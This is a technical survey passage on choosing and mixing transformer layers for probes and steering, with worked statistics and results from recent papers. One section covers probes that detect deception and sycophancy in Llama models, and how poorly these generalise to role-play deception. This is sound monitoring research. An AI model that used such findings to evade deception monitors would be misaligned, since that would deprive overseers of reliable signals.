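Here h_l is the token's vector at layer l, and a_l is a single trainable number for that layer. The weights s_l sum to one, so Σ s_l h_l is a weighted average. The scale factor γ sets the size of the result. Training adjusts γ and the a_l together with the task model, while the pretrained network can stay frozen. For a 12-layer network, this scalar mix adds only 13 parameters.

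A linear probe with weights W, applied to the mix, computes

W h_mix = γ · Σ s_l W h_l

The probe therefore applies the same W to every layer, which works only if the layers encode the label in similar directions. This is plausible in a residual stream, which carries earlier content forward. But if one layer had an entry of +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and another layer had the opposite signs, either layer alone would be enough to classify every review, while the average of the two entries would always be zero.

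Concatenation avoids this problem by placing the layers' vectors end to end, so that the probe has separate weights for each layer. However, this makes the probe larger. With 12 layers of 768 entries each and 100 classes, it has 921,600 weights instead of 76,800.

### When averaging helps

Suppose that, as with the poodles and beagles, a layer's values for two classes average +1 and −1 with noise of standard deviation 1, so a probe is 84% accurate. The table shows the effect of averaging this layer with a second one that has the same amount of noise.

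| Second layer | Signal in the average | Noise in the average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same signal, independent noise | ±1 | 0.71 | 92% |
| Same signal, identical noise | ±1 | 1 | 84% |
| No signal, independent noise | ±0.5 | 0.71 | 76% |
| No signal, exactly opposite noise | ±0.5 | 0 | 100% |

Averaging helps in the first row because independent errors partly cancel. Neighbouring layers of a residual stream share much of their content, so they are probably closer to the second row, where averaging doesn't help.

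In the third row, a learned mix could avoid the loss by giving the second layer almost no weight, but learning that weight requires enough labelled examples to distinguish the layers. Without them, equal weights are a reasonable hedge. They give 76%, while picking one of the two layers at random would give either 84% or 50%, an average of 67%.

### What a weight doesn't measure

The weights are an unreliable measure of how useful each layer is, because they also depend on each layer's scale. If everything in the second of the two layers with equal signal and independent noise is multiplied by ten, equal weights give only 86% accuracy, because the second layer dominates the sum. Getting back to 92% requires weights of 0.91 on the first layer and 0.09 on the second, although the layers are equally useful. Normalizing each layer before mixing makes the best weights equal again.

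Normalization doesn't solve the problem of correlated layers. If two layers have identical signal and noise, every pair of weights gives the same accuracy, so which layer gets more weight depends on the starting values and chance. In the last row of the table, the second layer is useless alone but should get half the weight because it cancels the first layer's noise.

These problems make it harder to interpret the weights that *HydraQE* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) reports for a system that judges speech translations. The system passes the original audio and a translation through Qwen3-ASR, a speech recognition model, and mixes its layers using sparsemax instead of softmax. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every layer's score and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the resulting weights sum to one. For example, scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 give weights of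 0.6, 0.4 and 0 with sparsemax, and 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18 with softmax.

With 29 layers to mix, equal weights would be about 0.034 each. After training, the weight was concentrated in layers 16 to 24, while the lowest and highest layers had almost none. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier connect this with earlier findings that the topmost layers specialize in predicting tokens.

That may be right, but their formula mixes the layers without normalizing them. Token vectors in decoders tend to be longer in late layers, so a top layer would need a smaller weight to contribute as much as an earlier one. They also adapted the network's attention modules during training, which could have changed what each layer encodes. The system agreed with human ratings more than all the baselines did at the sentence level, but without a version that uses only the final layer, we can't tell whether the mix helped.

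### Weights for each input and for each feature

The SUPERB benchmark compares speech models by freezing each one and training a small task model on a learned weighted sum of the frozen model's layers. This way, a speech model doesn't score badly just because its final layer suits the task poorly.

A scalar mix uses the same weights for every input, while attention over layers computes new weights for each input. Ciernik and colleagues (2026) applied attention over layers to vision transformers. In *LAYA*, Vessio (2025) tested a version in which a small network takes the vectors from all layers and scores each layer, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The table compares this version's accuracy with that of simpler methods, averaged over five runs.

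| Method | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 | Painting styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 88.3% | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| Concatenation | 87.9% | 71.6% | 81.7% |
| Scalar mix | 88.1% | 71.4% | 80.8% |
| Attention over layers | 88.3% | 72.1% | 79.7% |

Mixing layers made little difference on the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. For these, Vessio trained small networks together with each method, so the networks could learn to put what the task needed in their final layer. For the paintings, he used a frozen vision transformer, and every mixture beat its final layer by at least 13 points. Weights that varied with the input brought no further benefit there.

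The 13-point gain may not be entirely due to mixing. The mixtures had additional trained components, while the final layer had only a linear classifier. Vessio also didn't test earlier layers individually, and a single one might have produced much of the gain.

He also measured how much the attention model's confidence fell when he masked each layer, then compared these drops with the scalar mix's weights. The rank correlation was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.26 on clothing and 0.34 on paintings. The two low correlations give only weak support to the warning against treating a layer's weight as a measure of its usefulness, because the weights and the drops came from different models.

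*Head2Toe*, by Evci and colleagues, selects individual features from all layers instead of weighting whole layers. It concatenates the features and trains a linear classifier with a penalty proportional to

Σ_i √(Σ_c w_ic²)

where w_ic is the weight of feature i for class c. This penalty, called a group lasso, pushes all of a feature's weights towards zero together. The method then keeps the features with the largest values of the square root and trains a new classifier on them. It can therefore keep ten features from one layer and a thousand from another. A feature's scale still affects the size of its weights, so the features should have comparable scales here too.

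### Averaging Mistral's layers to generate images

*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* tested averaging layers with fixed, equal weights as a remedy for Mistral-7B's poor final layer. The researchers trained image generators that differed only in how they encoded the text. GPT-4o scored how well the pictures matched 1,600 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores varied randomly by about 0.004.

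| Encoding of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Mistral, final layer | 0.675 |
| Mistral, second-to-last layer | 0.710 |
| Mistral, layer 15 | 0.725 |
| Mistral, plain average of all layers | 0.731 |
| T5, final layer | 0.741 |
| Mistral, average of normalized layers | 0.769 |

The plain average was only slightly better than layer 15 and still worse than T5. Normalizing the layers first added another 0.038, which put Mistral ahead of T5. The normalized average also beat the final layer in Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, while T5 gained only 0.006 from it. T5's encoder doesn't predict the next token, so its final layer may have lost less information for the average to recover.

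The researchers tried only four of Mistral's layers individually, so one of the others may work better than layer 15. They may have tested so few because each generator took about a week to train on 32 GPUs. They also didn't test layer 15 alone with normalization, which would have shown how much of the improvement required several layers.

The benefit of normalization also depended on the judge. With the benchmark's original scoring model, the normalized average led layer 15 by 0.016 instead of 0.044. For an embedding model based on Gemma 2, the plain average scored higher than the normalized one under the original judge, at 0.809 to 0.801, but lower under GPT-4o.

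### Does simple aggregation fail?

Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, argue that naive aggregation can't recover the task-relevant information in a network's layers. (This is a separate paper from *Reading Between the Layers*, whose first author is also named Batra.) Their alternative, LOES, chooses a few layers that complement one another:

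1. Fit a ridge regression from each layer to the labels and choose the layer with the best score.
2. Remove from each remaining layer whatever the chosen layers can predict linearly.
3. Fit what is left to the part of the labels that the chosen layers haven't explained, and add the layer with the best score.
4. Repeat until there are three or four layers, then concatenate them after a small trained transformation of each.

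The score to minimise is

error + α(1 − isotropy) + γ · redundancy − η · class spread

Isotropy is high when a layer's representations vary by similar amounts in all directions. Redundancy measures similarity to the layers already chosen, and class spread measures how far apart the class averages lie. Adding the other terms to the error term raised accuracy from 90.9% to 96.0% when Batra and colleagues used four layers of ModernBERT, a 22-layer encoder, to sort voice assistant requests by topic.

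They compared LOES with simpler methods on DINOv2-S, a small frozen image model. The last column averages seven datasets.

| Method | Car models | All seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 49.4% | 73.5% |
| Learned weights over all layers | 49.6% | 75.0% |
| Last three layers, concatenated | 50.1% | 75.4% |
| Three layers chosen by LOES | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The learned weights achieved only about a third of LOES's gain. When Batra and colleagues trained the whole network without the additional loss they propose for that case, LOES's advantage over the final layer shrank from 4.6 points to about 2.

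Their other results weaken the general claim about aggregation. On the voice-assistant task and a similar one, the final layer of ModernBERT scored 78.1% and 62.8%, while four layers chosen by LOES scored 94.5% and 78.5%. Four layers picked at random reached 93.9% and 77.5%. Concatenating all 22 layers, with a learned transformation of each, also reached those scores. Most of the gain evidently came from including earlier layers, and a simple method could achieve it as long as each layer kept its own weights in the classifier.

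LOES did not always find the best combination either. In a test of all 220 sets of three layers in BERT-base, one set scored 1.2 points higher than LOES's choice on the voice-assistant task, and another scored 1.7 points higher on emotions. These sets were chosen by their test scores, so their lead is an upper bound.

The scalar mix was less predictable. With CLIP on Fakeddit, a dataset of misleading posts, it reached 89.7%, compared with 88.7% for the best LOES version and 87.9% for the final layer. But on a regression task with fashion products, its error was 637, against 527 for the final layer and 460 for LOES.

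LOES helped most where the final layer did badly. In wav2vec 2.0, three selected layers raised accuracy at recognising emotions in speech from 37.8% to 69.0%, which helps explain why a speech benchmark would use more than the final layer. DeiT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, did about 0.2 points worse with LOES on photographs of dogs and on a subset of ImageNet. Its final layer was already a very good choice for these images, which were similar to its training data.

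### A mixture or one layer

A single well-chosen layer can provide most of the improvement from a mixture. On the voice-assistant task, layer 3 of ModernBERT alone scored 92.5%, compared with 81.4% for the final layer in the same experiment and 96.0% for three selected layers, so it provided about three quarters of the improvement. With BERT-base, however, the single layer that LOES selected did slightly worse than the final one, while concatenating more layers kept raising the score, which reached 98.4% with ten layers.

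Averages of late layers are less promising. In *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications*, Gwak and Jung (2025) averaged up to the last ten layers of several decoders. The averages generally beat the final layer but not the best single layer. They don't describe choosing that layer on separate data, so its lead may be partly luck. Even the ten-layer average excluded Llama 2's best layer for film reviews, which was layer 20 of 32.

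Mixing layers can hurt performance when the final layer was trained for a task like the downstream one. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) tested a 12-layer model, already trained to compare sentences, on matching terms with their dictionary definitions. The right definition was among the ten closest for 55.2% of terms with the frozen final layer, but for only 39.2% with a mixture of the last four layers. After further training on synonyms and definitions, the final layer reached 65.4%, a scalar mix 65.1% and a mix with weights for each input 65.9%. Mohr and colleagues ran each version only once, so these last differences could be due to chance. They note that mixing may still help in models without earlier sentence training.

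A scalar mix adds very few parameters to fit, which is an advantage when labels are scarce. Concatenation is riskier because the probe grows with every layer. Choosing a single layer also takes labelled data, and trying many layers on a small validation set can favour one by chance. LOES chose layers almost as well with 64 labelled examples as with 512, giving accuracies of 95.9% and 96.0% on the voice-assistant task. But the final classifier was trained on the full training set, so this doesn't show that 64 labels are enough for the whole procedure.

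A single layer takes less storage and computation than a mixture. For 100,000 texts and a model with 32 layers of 4,096 entries, storing one pooled vector per text at two bytes per entry takes about 0.8 gigabytes for one layer and 26 gigabytes for all of them. Once the weights of a scalar mix are fixed, its output is no larger than one layer, but a new task will usually need different weights, so the user has to keep all the layers or run the model again. Any mixture that includes the final layer also requires running the whole network.

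## Choosing a layer when probing for a concept

A single layer is also easier to interpret than a mixture of layers, which matters when people probe a language model to learn about the model itself. They may want to know whether it distinguishes true statements from false ones, or to detect when it starts to deceive a user. In these cases, a careless choice of layer can lead to a false claim about what the model represents and at what depth, which can do more harm than losing a few points of accuracy.

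### A procedure in five steps

1. Decide which tokens the probe will read and how to pool them.
2. Train a probe at every layer on the training data, and score each one by cross-validation.
3. Choose a layer by a rule written down before the sweep.
4. Report the scores of that layer and the final layer on data that played no part in the first three steps.
5. Test the same probe on data from a different source.

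The choice of tokens comes before the choice of layer because it can determine what the probe learns. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Each of their deception examples has a system prompt describing the assistant as honest or deceptive, followed by a true fact cut off before the end. A probe given the system prompt could just detect the word "deceptive", so Bajwa and Poesio gave theirs only the tokens of the fact.

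The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a random example of the behaviour gets a higher score than a random example without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Signs that a conversation is high-stakes can appear anywhere in it, and on conversations from a new source, the three probes that used every token (0.74 to 0.77) beat the two that used only the last one (0.69). Sycophantic replies differed from candid ones mainly near the end, and a last-token probe detected them best. Users can often predict which tokens a probe should use from how the label arises. If they instead try three kinds of pooling at each of 32 layers, they have 96 candidates, and the best one is more likely to have scored well by luck.

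Five-fold cross-validation divides the training data into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Related examples must stay in the same part, because a probe trained on one could recognise another without having learned the concept. For example, TruthfulQA lists several true and false answers to each question, and two true answers can mean nearly the same thing. When Sadeghi and Becker (2026) probed three models with this dataset in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, they therefore kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. Users should also scale the features and tune the probe's penalty separately at each layer, because the length of the vectors varies with depth.

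Bajwa and Poesio took the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. For deception, this was layer 12, which tied with layer 13 at 1.000. But layers 11 to 20 all scored at least 0.996, so there is almost no reason to prefer layer 12 to its neighbours. A rule that allows for noise is more stable, such as taking the earliest layer within one standard error of the best, or keeping the final layer unless another layer clearly beats it.

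Comparing the two layers item by item helps with the fourth step. If layer 14 alone is right on 14 of 200 test items and the final layer alone is right on 8, the gain is 6/200, or 3 percentage points. Its standard error is √(14 + 8)/200, or about 2.3 points, so the gain is weak evidence for layer 14.

The fifth step can give very different results. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 on new examples of the kind they were trained on, but the best one reached only 0.71 on role-playing scenarios in which the honest and deceptive replies themselves differ. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reached 0.96 on these scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the difference, but the larger model's probe also read from a relatively earlier layer, at 28% depth instead of 38%. Comparing layers on some of the role-playing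 scenarios and reporting results on the rest would show whether another layer works better.

### The cost of choosing on the test data

Suppose that all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 85%, and that someone tests each on the same 200 items and reports the best. The standard error of each score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best layer would appear to reach about 90%. It would seem to beat the final layer by 5 points, although the two are equally good.

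Independence is the worst case, because layers tend to make the same errors. If every pair of layers has errors with correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks to

2.07 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

| Correlation of errors | Excess with 200 items | Excess with 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 0.8 | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.95 | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |

If the layers are equally good, picking the one that scored highest by chance doesn't make the probe worse, but it can lead to false claims, such as that the model represents the concept best at layer 14. Cross-validation alone doesn't prevent this, because the highest of 32 cross-validated scores is also partly due to chance. An unbiased score for the chosen layer requires data that wasn't used to train the probes or choose the layer.

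The size of the problem depends mostly on the number of items. Sadeghi and Becker had 2,938 held-out answers for truthfulness, with AUROC standard errors of about 0.004. Even if the errors were independent, picking the best of ten layers would inflate its AUROC by only about 0.006. They first chose each layer's probe from six candidates using the same held-out data. When they instead chose the probe on one half of that data and reported its score on the other half, the best layer stayed the same in all but one case.

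In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) trained probes to predict which of five personality traits a questionnaire statement concerns. They had only 60 statements. They trained on 59, tested on the remaining one and repeated this for all 60. Each statement therefore changes the accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and at a true accuracy of 85% the standard error would be 4.6 points. This is enough data to show that accuracy rises early and stays high from about 20% depth, but not to identify the best layer within that range. Harada and Hamada nevertheless used the layer with the highest accuracy for some of their later experiments.

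### High scores before the first block

A probe's score can mislead even when it is measured fairly. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. GPT-4o wrote pairs of short texts with similar sentence structures, and only one text in each pair expressed the concept. In one pair for ambition, Jake says "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and Sarah says "I need the followers to see this".

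In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the average of all token vectors recognised ambition with 87% accuracy at layer 0, before the first block. Each vector at layer 0 depends only on its own token, so this probe could use which words appeared but not their order. A probe on the last token alone had close to 50% accuracy at layer 0, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at the final layer. These later scores are only four or five points above the 87% achieved from the words alone, so they are weaker evidence that the network works out whether a text is about ambition than the rise from 50% suggests. A layer curve should therefore start at layer 0, and a classifier that only counts words is a useful second baseline.

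Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that the network does more than collect words, because averaging failed on longer texts. They used stories of 32 sentences, only two of which expressed the concept. At layer 13, the last-token probe's output rose at those two sentences and fell afterwards, but the output based on a running average did not. However, the running average covered the whole story so far, which would dilute any single sentence at any layer. Averaging the layer-0 vectors of only the current sentence would be a fairer test of whether words alone are enough.

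The size of the probe also affected which layer looked better. When the probe used every entry of the last token's vector, layer 15 and the final layer scored within a point of each other in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. When the researchers reduced the vectors to 80 entries, the final layer led by 3 to 8 points. For this concept, switching from the final layer to layer 15 would gain little, and would give worse results with a very small probe.

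### Control tasks

To check whether their probes had learned the concept on their own, Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes on random labels and tested them on the real ones. Accuracy fell to about 50%. However, random training labels contain no information about the real test labels, so even a probe that could memorise every training label would be expected to score 50%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check that does measure memorisation. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it in both the training and the test data. "Dog" might always belong to class 7. The network had no reason to encode these labels, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

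selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes and probes with a hidden layer had similar accuracy on the real labels, but the linear probes were more selective. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their ranking. In ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

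Suppose layer 1 scores 97% on the real labels and 72% on the control labels, and layer 2 scores 96% and 66%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 25 points at layer 1 and 30 at layer 2. Words are easier to identify at layer 1, so more of its accuracy could come from the probe memorising words and their usual parts of speech. Higher selectivity doesn't make layer 2 the better layer, though, because a layer can become more selective just by losing information about which word it represents. It is therefore better to treat low selectivity as a warning about a score than to choose the layer with the highest selectivity.

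Concepts that describe whole texts need a different control, because most texts occur only once and leave the probe nothing to memorise. Assigning a random label to each recurring topic or sentence template would serve the same purpose.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) compared random seeds and showed how easily the ranking of two layers can reverse. They proposed measuring how hard a label is to learn from a representation, as well as how accurately a probe predicts it. Their measure, description length, is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the representations but only the sender has the labels.

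In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to encode the next block, and repeat. The total is

L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y_j | h_j)

where the sum runs over all later labels, and p comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

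Suppose 800 texts, each belonging to one of two classes, are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. Encoding the labels in the first block takes 100 bits for any layer. At layer 10, the labels in the next three blocks take an average of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits each, for a total of 290 bits including the first block. At layer 20, they take 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 bits, for a total of 390. Layer 10 needs fewer examples to reach 0.2 bits per label, a difference that the last block alone would not show.

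Voita and Titov found that description length distinguished a trained network from a random one, and real labels from control labels, in some cases where accuracy hardly did. It was also more stable when they changed the probe's settings. Description length favors layers from which a probe can learn the label from few examples, so it is especially useful when labels are scarce.

### Amnesic probing

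Neither check reveals whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing it. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then deleted the direction it used. For a direction w of length one, this means replacing each representation h with

h − (w · h) w

They trained a new probe on the result and repeated the procedure until no linear probe could find the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words and compared this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

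The main finding of "Amnesic Probing" was that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions. The layer where a probe reads a property most accurately can therefore rank much lower when layers are compared by the effect of removing that property. The effect of removal is also hard to interpret, because later blocks may be able to reconstruct a property deleted early on, and a non-linear trace can survive the deletion.

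### Layers chosen in recent studies

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, chose layer 12 of Llama 3 8B because the representations of true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the variation within each group. Sadeghi and Becker instead decided in advance to use the layer at 44% of the model's depth. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, chose the layer where the probe's score rose most steeply, to study how a concept forms.

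| Study | Model and number of layers | Concept | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 32 | Truth | 12 | 38% |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | Deception | 12 | 38% |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | Sycophancy | 19 | 59% |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | High-stakes situations | 20 | 63% |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, 32 each | Truthfulness, sentiment, unknown answers | 14 | 44% |
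| Sadeghi and Becker | Gemma 3 12B, 48 | Truthfulness, sentiment, unknown answers | 21 | 44% |
| Palit and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 26 | Truthfulness | 14 | 54% |
| Palit and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 26 | Toxicity | 22 | 85% |

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. The order they found fits this, but they tested only three behaviours, and the datasets also differed in text length and in which tokens the probes used.

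The exact layer often matters little. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between 38% and 88% depth for any given model and concept. The AUROC at their fixed layer was always within 0.006 of the best layer's. They tested no deeper layers, so these results don't show how the final layer compares.

### Where a concept is readable and where it forms

A concept can stay readable in the residual stream long after the network has computed it. Palit and colleagues therefore argue that the layer with the highest accuracy may only be passing along a concept computed earlier. To find the layer where the network is building the concept, they look for the steepest rise in the average score of positive examples, and they also require accuracy at that layer to be close to its peak.

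Choosing the layer where a probe's score rises most steeply has weaknesses as a way to locate where a concept forms. The score is the dot product of the probe's direction with the residual stream, so it can rise just because token vectors get longer with depth. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, the steepest rise came at layer 22, although probes could detect toxicity from the early layers on. For truthfulness in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, it came at layer 1, where the probe was only 55% accurate.

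Palit and colleagues then traced what produced the probe's score. They replaced the feedforward modules with a model made of sparse features, most of which are inactive on any given text. This let them follow each feature's contribution to the probe's score and, separately, to the score of the most likely next token. They removed features that appeared in only one of these two traces:

| Gemma 2 2B | Average toxicity score | Next token changed |
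|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 102.5 | 0% |
| Features traced only from the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Features traced only from the next token | 101.8 | 100% |

The network can evidently represent toxicity through features that have little to do with the next token. This is why a probe can detect a toxic quotation even when the model continues with a harmless word. Part of the clean separation comes from the design, though, because Palit and colleagues excluded features that were important in both traces. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-specific features lowered the probe's score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93%.

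### Where an intervention works

People also use a probe's direction to steer a model, adding it to the residual stream to change what the model does. The best layer for steering can differ from the best layer for reading the concept. Sadeghi and Becker measured both at ten depths. For truthfulness, the steering effect is how much steering increased the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it is how much the model shifted towards positive words after "Overall, the experience was". The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

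| Layer | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.02 | 0.915 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.46 | 0.971 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.07 | 0.970 | 1.10 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.01 | 0.964 | 1.14 |

At layer 28, a probe could still detect truthfulness almost as well as at any other layer, but steering truthfulness no longer worked, although steering sentiment worked best there. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength separately at each layer, so the effects aren't strictly comparable. But they allowed more disturbance of unrelated text at layer 28 than at layer 4, so weaker steering doesn't explain why steering truthfulness failed there. The sentiment test may favour late layers because it measures only the next word, which a late change can affect directly.

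Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes situations and sycophancy best at layers 20 and 19, respectively, but steered best at layers 6 to 10. They steered by changing the vectors of a transcript's tokens, then asked the model whether the transcript showed the behaviour. The answer came at a later position, which could pick up the change only through attention in the remaining blocks. This test therefore favours early layers, even if late ones encode the behaviour equally well. Changing the model's answer also didn't guarantee a change in how it acted. On new deception scenarios and high-stakes conversations, steering hardly affected how strongly the model's replies showed the behaviour.

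Even at a single layer, the best direction for reading isn't usually the best one for steering. Let Δμ be the difference between the average representations of the two classes, and Σ the covariance within them. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

When λ is small, the direction puts little weight on entries that vary a lot within each class, which helps a probe. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ. Suppose two entries each average +1 with the concept and −1 without it, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the first entry and 10 in the second. The best probe gives the second entry almost no weight and has an AUROC of 0.92, while the mean difference weights both equally and has an AUROC of only 0.61. But if later layers rely on the second entry, adding the probe's direction to the activations will barely affect those layers.

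In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best reading direction. At the layer 44% of the way through the model, the best probe's direction steered truthfulness only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference when both had the same effect on unrelated text. In Gemma 3 12B, the mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness but still steered the model.

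Changing a probe's reading by intervening on the model is also weak evidence that the model's behaviour will change. Harada and Hamada forced neurons selective for one personality trait to extreme values. For some traits, this moved the probe's reading to the intended trait in more than 80% of cases, but it changed the trait name that the model generated much less reliably. Anyone who wants to steer a model should therefore choose the layer by its effect on behaviour, and run the final test on data that wasn't used to make that choice.

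### When to use the last layer

The final layer is the natural choice when probing for what the model is about to output, because the output head computes the next-token probabilities from it alone. Harada and Hamada's set-up is close to this case. Their prompt asked the model to name the trait, so the model and the probe both had to predict the same label from the last token's vector. It isn't surprising that the probe's accuracy stayed high through the final layers.

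The model's output may even make a probe unnecessary. Sadeghi and Becker asked models trivia questions and compared wrong answers that changed when the model answered again with wrong answers that it kept repeating. A probe at 44% depth separated the two kinds no better than the entropy of the first answer token, which is computed from the model's output probabilities. The probe was better at predicting whether any of six attempts would be correct, although among wrong answers alone it was better in only two of the three models.

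The argument for the final layer applies only to the next token. An answer that is still many tokens away may be easier to read from an earlier layer, as in the models that reason before answering.

The final layer is a sensible default when cross-validation finds no clear gain from another layer. Stopping at an early layer saves computation if the user needs only the probe's output. It saves almost no computation when the probe monitors the model as it generates text, because generation requires every layer anyway.
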